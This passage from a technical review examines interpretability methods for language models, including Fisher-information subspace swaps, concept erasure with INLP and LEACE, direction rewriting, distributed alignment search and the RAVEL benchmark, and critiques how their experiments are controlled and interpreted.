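The researchers usually kept 16 directions. Each base sentence had 10 rewordings and 64 variants that changed its meaning, and the researchers held out some of each kind for testing. The seven language models had 4 to 16 billion parameters.

The old covariance ratio is high if changes of meaning move the state far along v, whereas the new Fisher ratio is high if a small push along v would alter the output more when the model reads a sentence with a changed meaning than when it reads a rewording.

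Suppose a base sentence asks for the capital of France, and some edits reword the question while others ask for the country's currency. After the rewordings, "Paris" is likely and the model gives little probability to "euro" or "franc". After the currency edits, it gives those two tokens more probability. A direction that shifts probability between "euro" and "franc" would therefore tend to score well, even if the base and edited sentences don't differ along it.

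The intervention also differs from an ordinary subspace swap. The researchers represent each sentence by the average of its token states. To replace a component of this average, they subtract the base's average from the donor's within the subspace and add the difference to every base token's state at the intervention layer. If two base tokens have components of 1 and 3 and the donor's average is 5, the components become 4 and 6. The average matches the donor's, but the individual values may match neither input. Because every token changes, later attention layers also have no unaltered copy of the base sentence from the intervention layer.

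### The swaps at layer 10

The main swap experiment used three base sentences in each of the seven models, for a total of 21 cases. The researchers replaced either the 16-dimensional Fisher component or its complement at layer 10, and measured the KL divergence between the original and altered outputs. The table shows the averages. The value 0.114 was calculated from the 21 individual results.

| Component replaced | Reworded donor | Donor with changed meaning |
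|---|---|---|
| Fisher subspace | 0.003 | 3.790 |
| Complement | 0.114 | 2.040 |

In all 21 cases, swapping in the Fisher component had a larger effect when the donor had a different meaning than when it was a rewording. When the donor's meaning differed, the Fisher component also had a larger effect than the complement from the same donor, even though the complement contains more than 99% of the dimensions. Tanvir and Zhong conclude that sensitivity to meaning is concentrated in the Fisher subspace.

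However, swapping the complement also had more effect when the donor had a different meaning than when it was only reworded. This was true in all 21 cases, and the effect was on average about 18 times as large. The complement evidently carries a great deal of the meaning, whereas in the swaps with covariance-based subspaces, the complement responded about equally to both kinds of donor. The Fisher component's advantage over the complement was also sometimes tiny, such as 1.010 versus 1.000 for one sentence in LLaMA-3.

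The method should have some advantage, because it uses the output's gradients to choose directions that affect the output. Two useful controls would be swapping the 16 most sensitive directions, chosen without any contrast between rewording and changed meaning, and swapping a random subspace. The researchers report neither for these swaps, and they report only the distance from the base's output, not from the donor's.

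Of the 21 individual KL values for the Fisher component with a changed meaning, 14 are at most 0.05 above a whole number, such as 3.002, 4.013 and 6.008. If the decimals were evenly spread, only about one would be. Nothing in the definition of KL favours whole numbers, and the researchers don't comment on the pattern. The comparison with the complement depends on these values, so it needs replication before readers can rely much on their exact size.

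### Two subspaces that barely overlap

Tanvir and Zhong also compared the Fisher subspace directly with the covariance subspace, which had already passed this kind of test in the earlier paper. At five depths in each model, they divided the effect of a donor with a changed meaning by the effect of a reworded one. On average, this ratio was higher for the Fisher subspace in every model, but only by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.4.

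The Fisher and covariance subspaces at layer 10 overlap little, despite their similar results. The researchers measured the overlap with principal cosines. The first is the cosine of the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. Each later one is defined the same way, but only over vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. Principal cosines are all 1 for identical subspaces and all 0 for perpendicular ones. For the Fisher and covariance subspaces, the mean ranged from 0.056 to 0.071 across the seven language models.

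A calculation gives the value to expect by chance. Let the columns of U and V be perpendicular unit vectors that span two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space. The principal cosines are the singular values of UᵀV. If d is much larger than k, the entries of this k × k matrix behave approximately like independent normal random numbers with variance 1/d. The average singular value of such a matrix is approximately

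(8/3π) √(k/d) ≈ 0.85 √(k/d)

With k = 16, this ranges from 0.075 for the models with the smallest hidden states (d = 2,048) to 0.053 for those with the largest (d = 4,096). The observed overlap is therefore about what two random subspaces would have.

Unstable estimates do not explain this. Distance is measured from 0 (identical) to 1 (perpendicular). Repeating either method with different variants of the same sentence gave a distance of 0.38 to 0.51, while the distance between the two methods was 0.993 to 0.998.

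On average, only about 1% of a covariance direction's squared length lies in the Fisher subspace, so the two subspaces are almost perpendicular and each lies almost entirely in the other's complement. Nearly all of the invariant component under either method is therefore part of the nuisance component under the other. Both subspaces can pass the same swap test, so passing it does not show that a subspace is where the model keeps meaning.

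One possible reason is that meaning affects the state along so many directions that many different subspaces capture some of it. Another is that the test is too easy to pass. A change of meaning usually alters the output more than a rewording does, so even an arbitrary part of the difference between the two states may show the same gap. The complement's results fit both explanations, and swapping random 16-dimensional subspaces would help distinguish them.

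The two methods differ more clearly on the retrieval test, where a reworded sentence has to lie closer to the base sentence than five changed ones. The table gives averages over the seven models at layer 10. Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the rewording is closer to the base sentence than a changed sentence is. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the rewording's rank, so a rewording ranked second scores 0.5.

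| States compared | Pairwise accuracy | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher subspace | 0.959 | 0.931 |
| Full state | 0.949 | 0.921 |
| Contrastive PCA | 0.945 | 0.905 |
| PCA | 0.935 | 0.896 |
| Random subspace | 0.916 | 0.876 |
| Covariance subspace | 0.914 | 0.872 |

Sixteen Fisher directions slightly outperform the full state on both measures. They also rank the rewording first slightly more often, in 88.5% of cases compared with 87.3%. The selection did not use the distances that the test compares, so this result is better evidence than the swaps are that the Fisher subspace is related to meaning. On average, the covariance subspace again does no better than a random one, despite its results in the swaps. In Qwen2.5, however, it ranked the rewording first more often than any other method, including Fisher-IRG.

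A related test gives weaker evidence for the Fisher subspace. It measures how much farther the base is from a changed sentence than from a rewording, in cosine distance. This difference was largest in the Fisher subspace in all 21 combinations of model and layer, but all distances in that subspace tend to be larger, which also makes the differences larger. In Mistral at layer 10, a changed sentence was 5.2 times as far from the base as a rewording in the Fisher subspace and 6.0 times as far in the covariance subspace.

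### A Fisher component with almost no effect

The opposite result comes from *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026). Prompts can often be reconstructed from a model's hidden states, so services that store these states may reveal their users' prompts. Bell studied whether adding noise to the stored states could prevent this without ruining the model's predictions. Adding such noise requires knowing which directions the predictions depend on.

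Bell's subspace is computed from gradients, without contrasting meaning and wording. For each of 200 passages, Bell computed the gradient g of the model's loss on the actual next token with respect to the last token's hidden state at the middle layer of Mistral-7B. The average of g gᵀ over the passages approximates the Fisher information averaged over texts. It is an approximation because the exact definition averages over the model's own predictions instead of using the actual next token. The Fisher subspace is spanned by the 128 leading eigenvectors of this matrix, out of 4,096 dimensions.

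In the swap experiment, Bell took 25 pairs of unrelated passages, replaced either the Fisher component or its complement with the donor's, and ran the remaining layers. The table shows the median KL from each of the two original outputs and how often the altered run's most likely token matched that of each original.

| Component replaced | KL from base | KL from donor | Same top token as base | Same top token as donor |
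|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10.4 | 100% | 8% |
| Fisher subspace | 0.03 | 10.4 | 96% | 8% |
| Complement | 5.91 | 0.59 | 12% | 52% |

Replacing the most sensitive directions barely changed the prediction. Replacing the rest, while keeping the base's Fisher component, moved the prediction most of the way to the donor's. The distances from the donor in the table show that this swap transferred the donor's prediction and did not merely disrupt the base's.

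Bell concludes that the information the model uses for its prediction lies in the complement. On this view, the Fisher information shows where a small disturbance would do the most damage, which need not be where the model stores its prediction. Bell compares the subspace to a seismograph that responds strongly to a narrow band of frequencies, when most of the earthquake's signal lies outside that band.

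Deleting the component had similar results. In six newer models, including Mistral, removing the Fisher component produced a KL divergence of at most 0.2 nats, while keeping only that component produced 1.4 to 10.5 nats. Bell argues that ½ δᵀFδ would predict a large effect from the deletion, because the removed component lies along sensitive directions. The small effect would then mean that later layers can recover from the altered state. The pattern reversed in three sizes of GPT-2, where deleting the Fisher component produced 5.9 to 7.0 nats, more than keeping only that component did. The finding therefore does not hold for all transformers.

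### How sensitive the swapped directions were

The swap in Mistral may have had a small effect because the two inputs differ little along the swapped directions, which is a simpler explanation than repair by later layers. A swap's effect depends on this difference as well as on the output's sensitivity. In the two-axis example, suppose the base and the donor differ by 0.2 along the sensitive axis and by 20 along the insensitive one. Swapping the sensitive coordinate then gives a KL of 0.006, and swapping the insensitive one gives 0.30, fifty times as much.

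Bell's measurements suggest that swapping the Fisher subspace and swapping its complement moved the state by very different distances. Bell estimates that the Fisher subspace in Mistral contains about 3% of the squared distance between two passages' states, roughly what a random 128-dimensional subspace would contain. The complement swap therefore accounted for about 97% of the squared distance, which makes it close to a whole-state swap.

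The subspace may not have been especially sensitive on the test passages either. Two hundred gradients span at most 200 directions, so 128 directions can easily contain most of their squared length. To check whether such a subspace also describes other text, Bell drew 400 new passages, found the leading 128 directions for one half, and measured how much of the other half's gradients they contained. In Mistral, these directions contained 99.3% of the squared length for the half used to find them and 6.7% for the other half, compared with 3.1% expected by chance.

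On new text, such a subspace is therefore only about twice as sensitive as a random one. Bell warns that these subspaces should be treated as descriptions of the calibration sample, but the interpretation of the swap still assumes that they are the directions to which the model's output is most sensitive. Because the subspace is so unreliable, the swap provides little evidence about whether truly sensitive directions carry the prediction.

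The smaller models give Bell's explanation some support. Bell used 2,000 passages for these models, which should give a more reliable subspace. In TinyLlama, which has 2,048 dimensions, the leading 128 directions contained 58% of the squared length of the calibration gradients, yet deleting the component along them raised the loss by only 0.006 nats. Bell did not repeat the split-half check on this model and deleted the component instead of swapping it, but the result is still evidence that a model can do without a component along directions to which its output seems sensitive.

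### What could reconcile the two results

The studies differ in almost every choice that could affect a swap.

| | Fisher-IRG | Privacy study |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Sensitive after changes of meaning, less so after rewordings | Sensitive on average |
| Text used to find the subspace | Variants of the sentence tested | 200 other passages |
| Dimensions | 16 | 128 |
| Layer | 10 | 16 of 32 in Mistral-7B |
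| Tokens altered | All, by the same vector | The last |
| Donor | Variant of the same sentence | Unrelated passage |
| Cases | 3 sentences in each of 7 models | 25 pairs in one model |
| Reported distance | From the base's output | From both outputs |

The two studies' results conflict for the Fisher component but agree more closely for the complement. Swapping the Fisher component moved the output by a median of only 0.03 nats in Bell's experiments, but by 0.08, 3.00 and 2.00 in Tanvir and Zhong's three Mistral cases. Swapping the complement moved it by 5.91 nats in Bell's Mistral experiments, and by 0.07, 1.21 and 1.65 in Tanvir and Zhong's three cases, where the replacement came from a changed version of the sentence. Two of those three effects are substantial, and effects smaller than Bell's are unsurprising when the donor differs from the base in only part of its meaning.

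The most plausible explanation for the opposite results is the text from which each subspace was estimated. The split-half check suggests that Mistral is sensitive to very different directions in different texts. Tanvir and Zhong estimate these directions from close variants of the sentence they test, so the tokens that matter for the donor probably also mattered when the directions were selected. Bell estimates them from unrelated text and applies them to new passages, where most of the relevant gradients lie in other directions. The number of dimensions doesn't explain the results, because the larger subspace had the smaller effect.

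The choice of tokens probably explains part of the difference, because a change at the last token leaves the earlier positions intact. It cannot explain all of it, because Bell's complement swap also changed only the last token and still moved the prediction most of the way to the donor's.

Swapping several subspaces of equal dimension between the same pairs of inputs would test these explanations. One subspace would come from the gradients of the two inputs, one from unrelated text, and one from random directions. If the source of the subspace explains the conflict, only the first swap should move the output substantially towards the donor's. If that swap also has little effect despite a large ½ δᵀFδ, Bell's view that later layers compensate would become more convincing.

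## Erasing, rescaling and rewriting a single direction

A researcher can test a chosen direction without taking a value from a donor. The table shows three common edits, assuming the direction has length one.

| Edit | New state | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | h − (u·h)u | Does the model need this component? |
| Setting a value | h + (α − u·h)u | How does the output depend on the component's value? |
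| Rewriting | h − (u_C·h)u_C + βu_D | Does replacing concept C with concept D lead to D's answer? |

Rewriting uses two directions because concepts such as "black hole" and "volcano" may each have their own direction. Singular and plural, by contrast, may be two values along one direction.

### Why deletion can leave an unnatural state

Deletion sets a component to zero, which may not be a neutral value. Suppose the coordinate along u is about 8 for singular subjects and 12 for plural ones. Zero is further from both values than they are from each other. Setting the coordinate to the average, 10, changes the state less, but real sentences may not have that value either.

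Deleting a direction also shortens the state. *Shielded Representations* (2023) mentions this as a limitation of methods that project repeatedly, since enough projections reduce the state to zero. Normalisation then enlarges whatever is left. If the output changes, the model may have needed the deleted information, or the later layers may have received a state unlike any they normally process. Researchers often delete random directions as a control, but this only helps if the random deletions move the state about as far as the deletion being tested.

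### Finding the directions to erase

Concept erasure starts from hidden states labelled with a concept, such as the gender of the person described, and looks for an edit that makes the label impossible to predict from them. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the label, then projects every state onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors that its weights map to zero. A new classifier can often still predict the label from the projected states, because several directions may each carry part of the information. INLP therefore repeats the training and projection until new classifiers do no better than chance.

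*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes R-LACE, a later method, as an adversarial game between a linear classifier trained to recover the concept and a linear edit trained to prevent that. A limit on the edit's rank keeps it from deleting many directions.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) found an exact solution, called *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure). They proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if, and only if, the average state is the same for every label. The "if" part holds because a linear classifier's average score over a class equals its score at the class's average state. With a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, the average loss is never lower than the loss at the average score. So if all classes have the same average state, giving every example the classifier's score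 at that state does at least as well as the classifier.

Many edits make the averages equal, and LEACE is the linear one that moves the states least, measured by mean squared distance. For a concept with two values, let d be the difference between the class means, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the states. LEACE then simplifies to

h_new = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·d)] d, with w = Σ⁻¹d

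A simpler method, mean projection, deletes the component along d:

h_new = h − [(d·h) / (d·d)] d

Both edits move the state along d, but by different amounts. A two-dimensional example, based on one in the LEACE paper, shows why the difference matters. The first coordinate x₁ and the concept z are each −1 or 1, independently and with equal probability. The second coordinate is x₂ = x₁ + z. The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so d lies along the second axis.

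| x₁ | z | State | After mean projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Mean squared change | | | 2 | 1 |

Both edits remove z completely, but mean projection also deletes the copy of x₁ in the second coordinate. LEACE subtracts only z. If a later layer uses only the second coordinate, mean projection removes its only source of x₁, and a researcher could wrongly attribute the resulting damage to the loss of z.

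INLP changes the representations even more in this example. Its first classifier would use x₂ − x₁, which equals z. After the first projection, both coordinates equal x₁ + z/2. A new classifier can still predict z from this with 75% accuracy, so INLP projects again. The second projection leaves (0, 0) for every input, a mean squared change of 3.

The methods also give different results on real models. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase parts of speech from one layer of BERT, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left the labels partly predictable. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that a single mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the nearest neighbours of other words less. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations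 of short biographies, only LEACE reduced classifiers' accuracy on gender to chance with a small edit, though R-LACE came close. With LEACE, accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

### From amnesic probing to AlterRep

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues used INLP to introduce amnesic probing, which erases a concept from a layer and measures how much worse the model gets at predicting words. Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT. The effect was largest at layer 6 with INLP, but with LEACE it was mild until layer 8 and largest at layer 11. The earlier peak may therefore come from the hundreds of dimensions that INLP removed rather than from the loss of part-of-speech information.

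They also erased part-of-speech information at every layer of larger models, fitting each edit to the states produced by the previous edits. They compared LEACE with SAL, a method equivalent to mean projection when the concept has two values. The table gives prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. Random erasure removes the same number of dimensions.

| Model | Unaltered | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
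|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

An experiment with SAL alone would have greatly overestimated how much these models rely on parts of speech. Even with LEACE, Pythia 12B did worse than a baseline that uses only each token's overall frequency. A model without grammatical categories should still use the topic of a text, so some of this loss probably comes from states that later layers cannot process normally.

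AlterRep, another method from 2021, avoids some of this ambiguity by setting a component to a chosen value, which allows a more specific prediction. In the original experiment, described in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024), researchers trained probes to detect whether a word was inside a relative clause. They then moved BERT's state at a hidden verb to the "inside" or "outside" side of the probes' boundary.

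For example, in "The boys that the teacher knows are tall", "are" comes after the relative clause and agrees with "boys". If the state wrongly encodes this verb as inside the clause, BERT should be more likely to make it agree with "teacher". As predicted, moving the state towards "inside" increased agreement errors and moving it towards "outside" reduced them. General damage to the state would probably have increased errors in both cases.

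### What linear erasure leaves behind

Equal class means prevent only linear classifiers from recovering the class. Suppose the state is equally likely to be (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for a true statement, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for a false one. Both class means are (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing, but the product of the coordinates is 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. Later layers are nonlinear and could use such a pattern. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, blocking every nonlinear classifier while preserving the other information is intractable.

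Even a linear classifier may recover the concept within a subgroup. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* for concepts that correlate with another label. Take gender and two professions, and suppose an edit gives men and women the same average state within each profession, m₀ in one and m₁ in the other. If the share of women in the second profession exceeds the share of men by β, the overall averages for women and men differ by

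β(m₁ − m₀)

LEACE makes this difference zero. If β is not zero, that requires m₁ = m₀, which would also make the professions linearly indistinguishable. An edit that equalises the overall averages but keeps the professions distinguishable must therefore leave gender readable within at least one profession.

He and colleagues tested this on four vision models, not on language models, using 85 pairs of facial attributes. After LEACE, attributes remained readable within groups in all four models. The proof, however, applies to vectors from any model. If linear erasure leaves a language model's output unchanged, the model may still be using what the erasure left behind.

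### A direction that a probe reads but the model does not express

*Causal Tongue-Tie*, the earlier example of models that fail to use information in their hidden states, also applies deletion, value-setting and a whole-state swap. Some of its questions contradict common sense, for example by describing a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. On 80 such questions, a probe trained only on commonsense questions reached an accuracy of 0.97–1.00 across nine models, compared with 0.35–0.53 for the models' yes/no answers. But the probe depended partly on wording. In a test with five phrasings, probes trained on one phrasing averaged 0.67 accuracy on the others.

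The researchers intervened on layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B. They took pairs of commonsense prompts, one asking whether A causes B and the other whether B causes A, and found the direction along which the two states differed most. They then deleted this direction from both states and measured the change in the KL divergence between the two outputs, averaged over 30 pairs.

| What the researchers removed | Change in KL between the paired outputs |
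|---|---|
| Causal direction | −96.3% |
| Sham direction, from prompts about made-up things | −31.7% |
| Random direction | +0.7% |
| Label information, using LEACE | −21.6% |

The researchers conclude that the model uses the causal direction to distinguish the prompts. But they chose this direction because the states differed so much along it, and a random direction in thousands of dimensions contains almost none of that difference. The LEACE result also complicates the conclusion, because LEACE should remove everything a linear probe could use to predict the label, yet most of the divergence remained. Much of the difference between the outputs therefore seems not to depend on the information the probe uses.

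Deletion may also have produced an unnatural state. On commonsense questions, the coordinate along the causal direction averaged 26.25 with a standard deviation of 3.79, so setting it to zero put it almost seven standard deviations from the mean. If this pushed both prompts towards the same meaningless output, the KL between the paired outputs would also fall. The researchers argue that an unnatural state would have caused similar drops for the sham and random directions. That would follow only if those deletions moved the state equally far, but they seem to have moved it much less, since the values used for these directions in the next experiment were −14.03 and −10.32.

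In that experiment, the researchers set the coordinate to a fixed value on all 80 questions that contradicted common sense.

| Edit | Accuracy | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.675 |
| Causal direction, commonsense average (26.25) | 0.512 | 0.688 |
| Causal direction, two standard deviations higher (33.83) | 0.487 | 0.713 |
| Sham direction | 0.512 | 0.688 |
| Random direction | 0.500 | 0.675 |

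None of the edits had a detectable effect. The researchers treat this as inconclusive because the 95% interval for accuracy extends about 11 percentage points in each direction. The first edit was also small because the coordinate already averaged 24.09 on these questions, about half a standard deviation below the commonsense average.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of this edit. The edit sets the same value for every question, but "yes" is correct for only 47.5% of them. If the edit turned every answer into "yes", accuracy would be 47.5%, almost the same as before. The share of "yes" answers would show such a change, but even the largest edit produced only three more "yes" answers across the 80 questions.

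Finally, the researchers took the 42 questions the model had answered incorrectly and replaced the last token's entire state with one from a commonsense question it had answered correctly. This corrected 24 answers (57%). Using a state from another question chosen at random corrected 13, and adding the average difference between donor and base states corrected 8. The researchers conclude that the full state carries enough information to correct more than half of the errors, even though changing the single coordinate does not.

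However, layer 27 is the model's last layer, so replacing the whole state there makes the model give its answer to the donor question. All 42 original answers were wrong and there were only two options, so the new answer counted as correct whenever it was the opposite of the original one. The 57% therefore measures how often the model gave opposite answers to the paired questions. It does not show that the donor's state contained anything about the original question.

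### Replacing one intermediate concept with another

In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) tested rewriting on prompts with an unstated intermediate concept. One prompt asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", the model presumably first identifies the object as a black hole. Each prompt has a partner that asks for the same relation but requires a different concept. Testing the 1,200 pairs both ways gave 2,400 trials for each of five models.

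To find a concept's direction, the researchers put its name in a fixed prompt, followed by an unrelated sentence about the capital of France. They subtracted the usual state at each position from the model's state, then averaged the differences over parts of that sentence. To use the direction at another layer, they looked for a vector there with a similar estimated effect on the final layer. This procedure doesn't use the results of the swaps, whereas training the subspaces in the next section does.

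They then ran the prompt that requires concept C and edited its states at a fixed set of layers. They deleted C's component at the last 12 positions and added the direction of the partner's concept, D, at the last n positions, where n is the number of tokens in D. They added D's direction with strength β, the absolute size of D's component at the end of the partner prompt.

This edit does not exactly exchange two coordinates if the directions overlap. Suppose u_C = (1, 0), u_D = (0.6, 0.8), the state is (5, 2) and β = 4. Deleting C's component gives (0, 2), and adding 4u_D gives (2.4, 5.2). The component along C is now 2.4 instead of 0, and the component along D is 5.6 instead of 4.

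The researchers counted a swap as clean if the partner's answer was among the model's ten highest-ranked answers and the original answer was not. The table gives the percentage of clean swaps. Template Lens is an earlier method that derives a concept's direction from texts that naturally lead up to the concept.

| Model | Delete and add | Add only | Delete only | Add a random direction | Delete and add, Template Lens |
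|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.2 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 7.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 44.2 | 31.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.9 | 24.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15.7 | 6.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.0 | 54.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 9.8 |

With another method of estimating effects on the final layer, the full edit succeeded in 18.9–59.4% of trials. Controls tested each half of the edit separately. Deletion alone left the original answer in the top ten in only 30–43% of trials, compared with 90–97% after adding a random direction, but it brought in the partner's answer in only 4–5% of trials. Adding D's direction alone brought in the partner's answer in 20–58% of trials, though the original answer often remained as well.

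The random directions had the same strength as D's direction, so a disturbance of that size is not enough to produce the partner's answer. The control does not show how D's direction produces it. The model may apply the prompt's relation to the new concept, as Gong and colleagues suggest, or the direction may just make words associated with that concept more likely, including the expected answer. Writing the same concept into prompts with different relations would help distinguish these explanations. If the model applies the relation, writing in "black hole" should produce "event horizon" only when the prompt is about a boundary.

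The full edit failed to produce a clean swap in 41–84% of trials. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not represent the intermediate concept a prompt seems to require, which would leave little for the edit to replace.

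## Training a subspace to carry one attribute of an entity

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a subspace on the outputs of swaps, so it needs a hypothesis that predicts an output for every pair of inputs. The hypothesis is a causal model, a short list of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others.

### Causal abstraction in a two-digit sum

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use the example of two-digit addition. The hypothesis is that a language model adds in the way schools teach:

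- carry = 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more, otherwise 0
- ones = the last digit of the sum of the ones digits
- tens = the sum of the tens digits, plus the carry

On the base input 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the result is 42. On the donor input 30 + 47, the carry is 0 and the result is 77. A swap in the causal model keeps the base's digits but takes the carry from the donor. The tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the ones digit is still 2, so the causal model returns 32.

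The matching swap in the network replaces the hidden state's component in the subspace that supposedly holds the carry with the donor's component. If the network then also outputs 32, this pair supports the hypothesis. The test is demanding because 32 is not the correct answer to either input. A swap that had no effect would give 42, and one that copied the donor's answer would give 77.

If the two results agree for every pair of inputs, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning it leaves out detail but responds to swaps in the same way. The results rarely agree for every pair in trained networks, so researchers report interchange accuracy, the share of pairs that agree. Correct sums alone would be much weaker evidence, because a network that had memorised every sum would also add correctly without having a carry to swap.

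### The steps of DAS

The causal model predicts the output but doesn't specify the subspace. DAS searches for it as follows:

1. The researcher freezes the network's weights and chooses a site, a variable of the causal model and a number of dimensions, k.
2. An orthogonal matrix R, random at first, rotates the two hidden states into new coordinates, Rh_base and Rh_donor.
3. The donor's first k coordinates replace the base's, and the transpose of R rotates the result back.
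4. The frozen later layers compute the output. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the answer that the causal model predicts.
5. Gradient descent adjusts R to reduce the loss, and the process repeats over many pairs.

If R_k is the first k rows of R, steps 2 and 3 are the ordinary subspace swap with P = R_kᵀR_k. Training therefore changes only which directions the swap replaces. Researchers usually try several values of k. In 2023, Wu and colleagues introduced Boundless DAS, which learns k along with R by gradient descent.

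Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) count as true, but (A, B, C, C) does not. They hypothesized that the network computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In the first layer, which had 16 neurons, DAS found subspaces with an interchange accuracy of 100%, while a brute-force search over whole neurons reached only 60%. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the training pairs. Accuracy for a rival hypothesis, that the network stores the identity of the first object, stayed near the chance level of 50%, so DAS could not make every hypothesis fit in a network this small.

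They also returned to their earlier BERT task, with its pairs of sentences that differ by one word. Using DAS, they found a subspace for the relation between the two words with 100% accuracy. Inside it, they found a smaller subspace that held only the identity of one word, with 97–98% accuracy. The larger subspace therefore held the identities of both words rather than the relation between them. The original test could not distinguish these possibilities because swapping both words has the same effect on the answer as swapping their relation.

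### A larger effect along the wrong direction

A search that only tries to change an answer can also settle on the wrong direction. Take the earlier two-neuron network that returns "true" only if both inputs are 1. Its first input lies at an angle of 20° to the first neuron's axis. Suppose a search uses only the base (0, 1) and the donor (1, 1), and looks for the direction whose swap gives the highest output. For a direction at angle θ, that output is

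cos(θ − 20°)(cos θ + sin θ) − 1.20

A positive output means "true". The second test in the table uses a donor with the same first input as the base, so swapping the first input should change nothing.

| Direction | Base (0, 1), donor (1, 1): should become true | Base (1, 1), donor (1, 0): should stay true |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (first neuron) | −0.26 | 0.42 |
| 20° (first input) | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 32.5° | 0.15 | −0.22 |

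The output in the first test is highest for a direction of 32.5°, not 20°. That direction also carries part of the second input, but the first test can't detect this because both inputs have the same second value. The second test does detect it, because the swap wrongly changes the answer to "false". Measuring the size of the intended effect more precisely would not have revealed the error.

### Changing a city's country but not its language

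*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around this second kind of test. It covers five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each type has at least 500 entities and at least four attributes. For the 3,552 cities, the attributes are country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone and continent.

Suppose a method has found a subspace for the continent. The base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of", and the donor is a sentence about Tokyo. After the swap at the last token of "Paris", the model should answer "Asia". With the same swap in "People in Paris speak", it should still answer "French". Two scores measure these requirements:

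- cause: the share of swaps after which a question about the target attribute gets the donor's answer
- isolation: the share of swaps after which a question about another attribute keeps the base's answer, averaged over the other attributes

The overall score is the average of the cause and isolation scores. A whole-state swap could score highly on cause but should score badly on isolation, because it replaces everything the model has stored about Paris at that site. A swap with no effect would score almost perfectly on isolation and near zero on cause, which averages to about 50%, so an overall score near 50% is poor.

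Ordinary DAS trains only for cause. Huang and colleagues introduced multi-task DAS, which trains for both:

loss = loss_cause + average of loss_isolation over the other attributes

The second term penalises the subspace when swapping it changes the model's answer to a question about another attribute. The experiments compared eight methods on Llama2-7B, using only questions that the model answered correctly. One test used entities absent from the training data, and the other used new prompts about entities in the training data. The table gives each method's best score across layers, in percent, averaged over attributes and entity types.

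| Method | What it swaps | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task DAS | Subspace trained for cause and isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 |
| DAS | Subspace trained for cause | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task masking | Coordinates chosen for cause and isolation | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Masking | Coordinates chosen for cause | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Adversarial probe | Directions that predict the attribute | 48.8 | 50.9 |
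| Sparse autoencoder | Learned features that predict the attribute | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| PCA | Principal components that predict the attribute | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Whole-state swap | Everything | 40.5 | 39.5 |

Methods trained on the outputs of swaps did best, and adding the isolation term helped further. Some of this advantage is expected, because multi-task DAS trains directly on what the benchmark measures. On new entities, the bottom four methods scored lower than a swap with no effect should.

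Ordinary DAS often changed several attributes at once. Swapping the subspace trained to carry the continent also changed the time zone in 62% of cases. Multi-task DAS largely removed such side effects, but it could not separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, so Huang and colleagues suggest that the model may not store these attributes separately.

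The isolation score may also be low because it treats the attributes as separate variables, none of which causes another. But a city's country determines its continent, and the model might compute the continent from the country after the site of the swap. Changing the country should then change the continent too, so even a perfect subspace for the country would get a lower isolation score.

For the country subspace, isolation rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. Huang and colleagues interpret this as the attributes gradually separating. Isolation could also rise because later layers use the city's token less, so the swap would change every answer less often. The cause score would then fall too, so the two scores have to be interpreted together.

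### The standing in MIB

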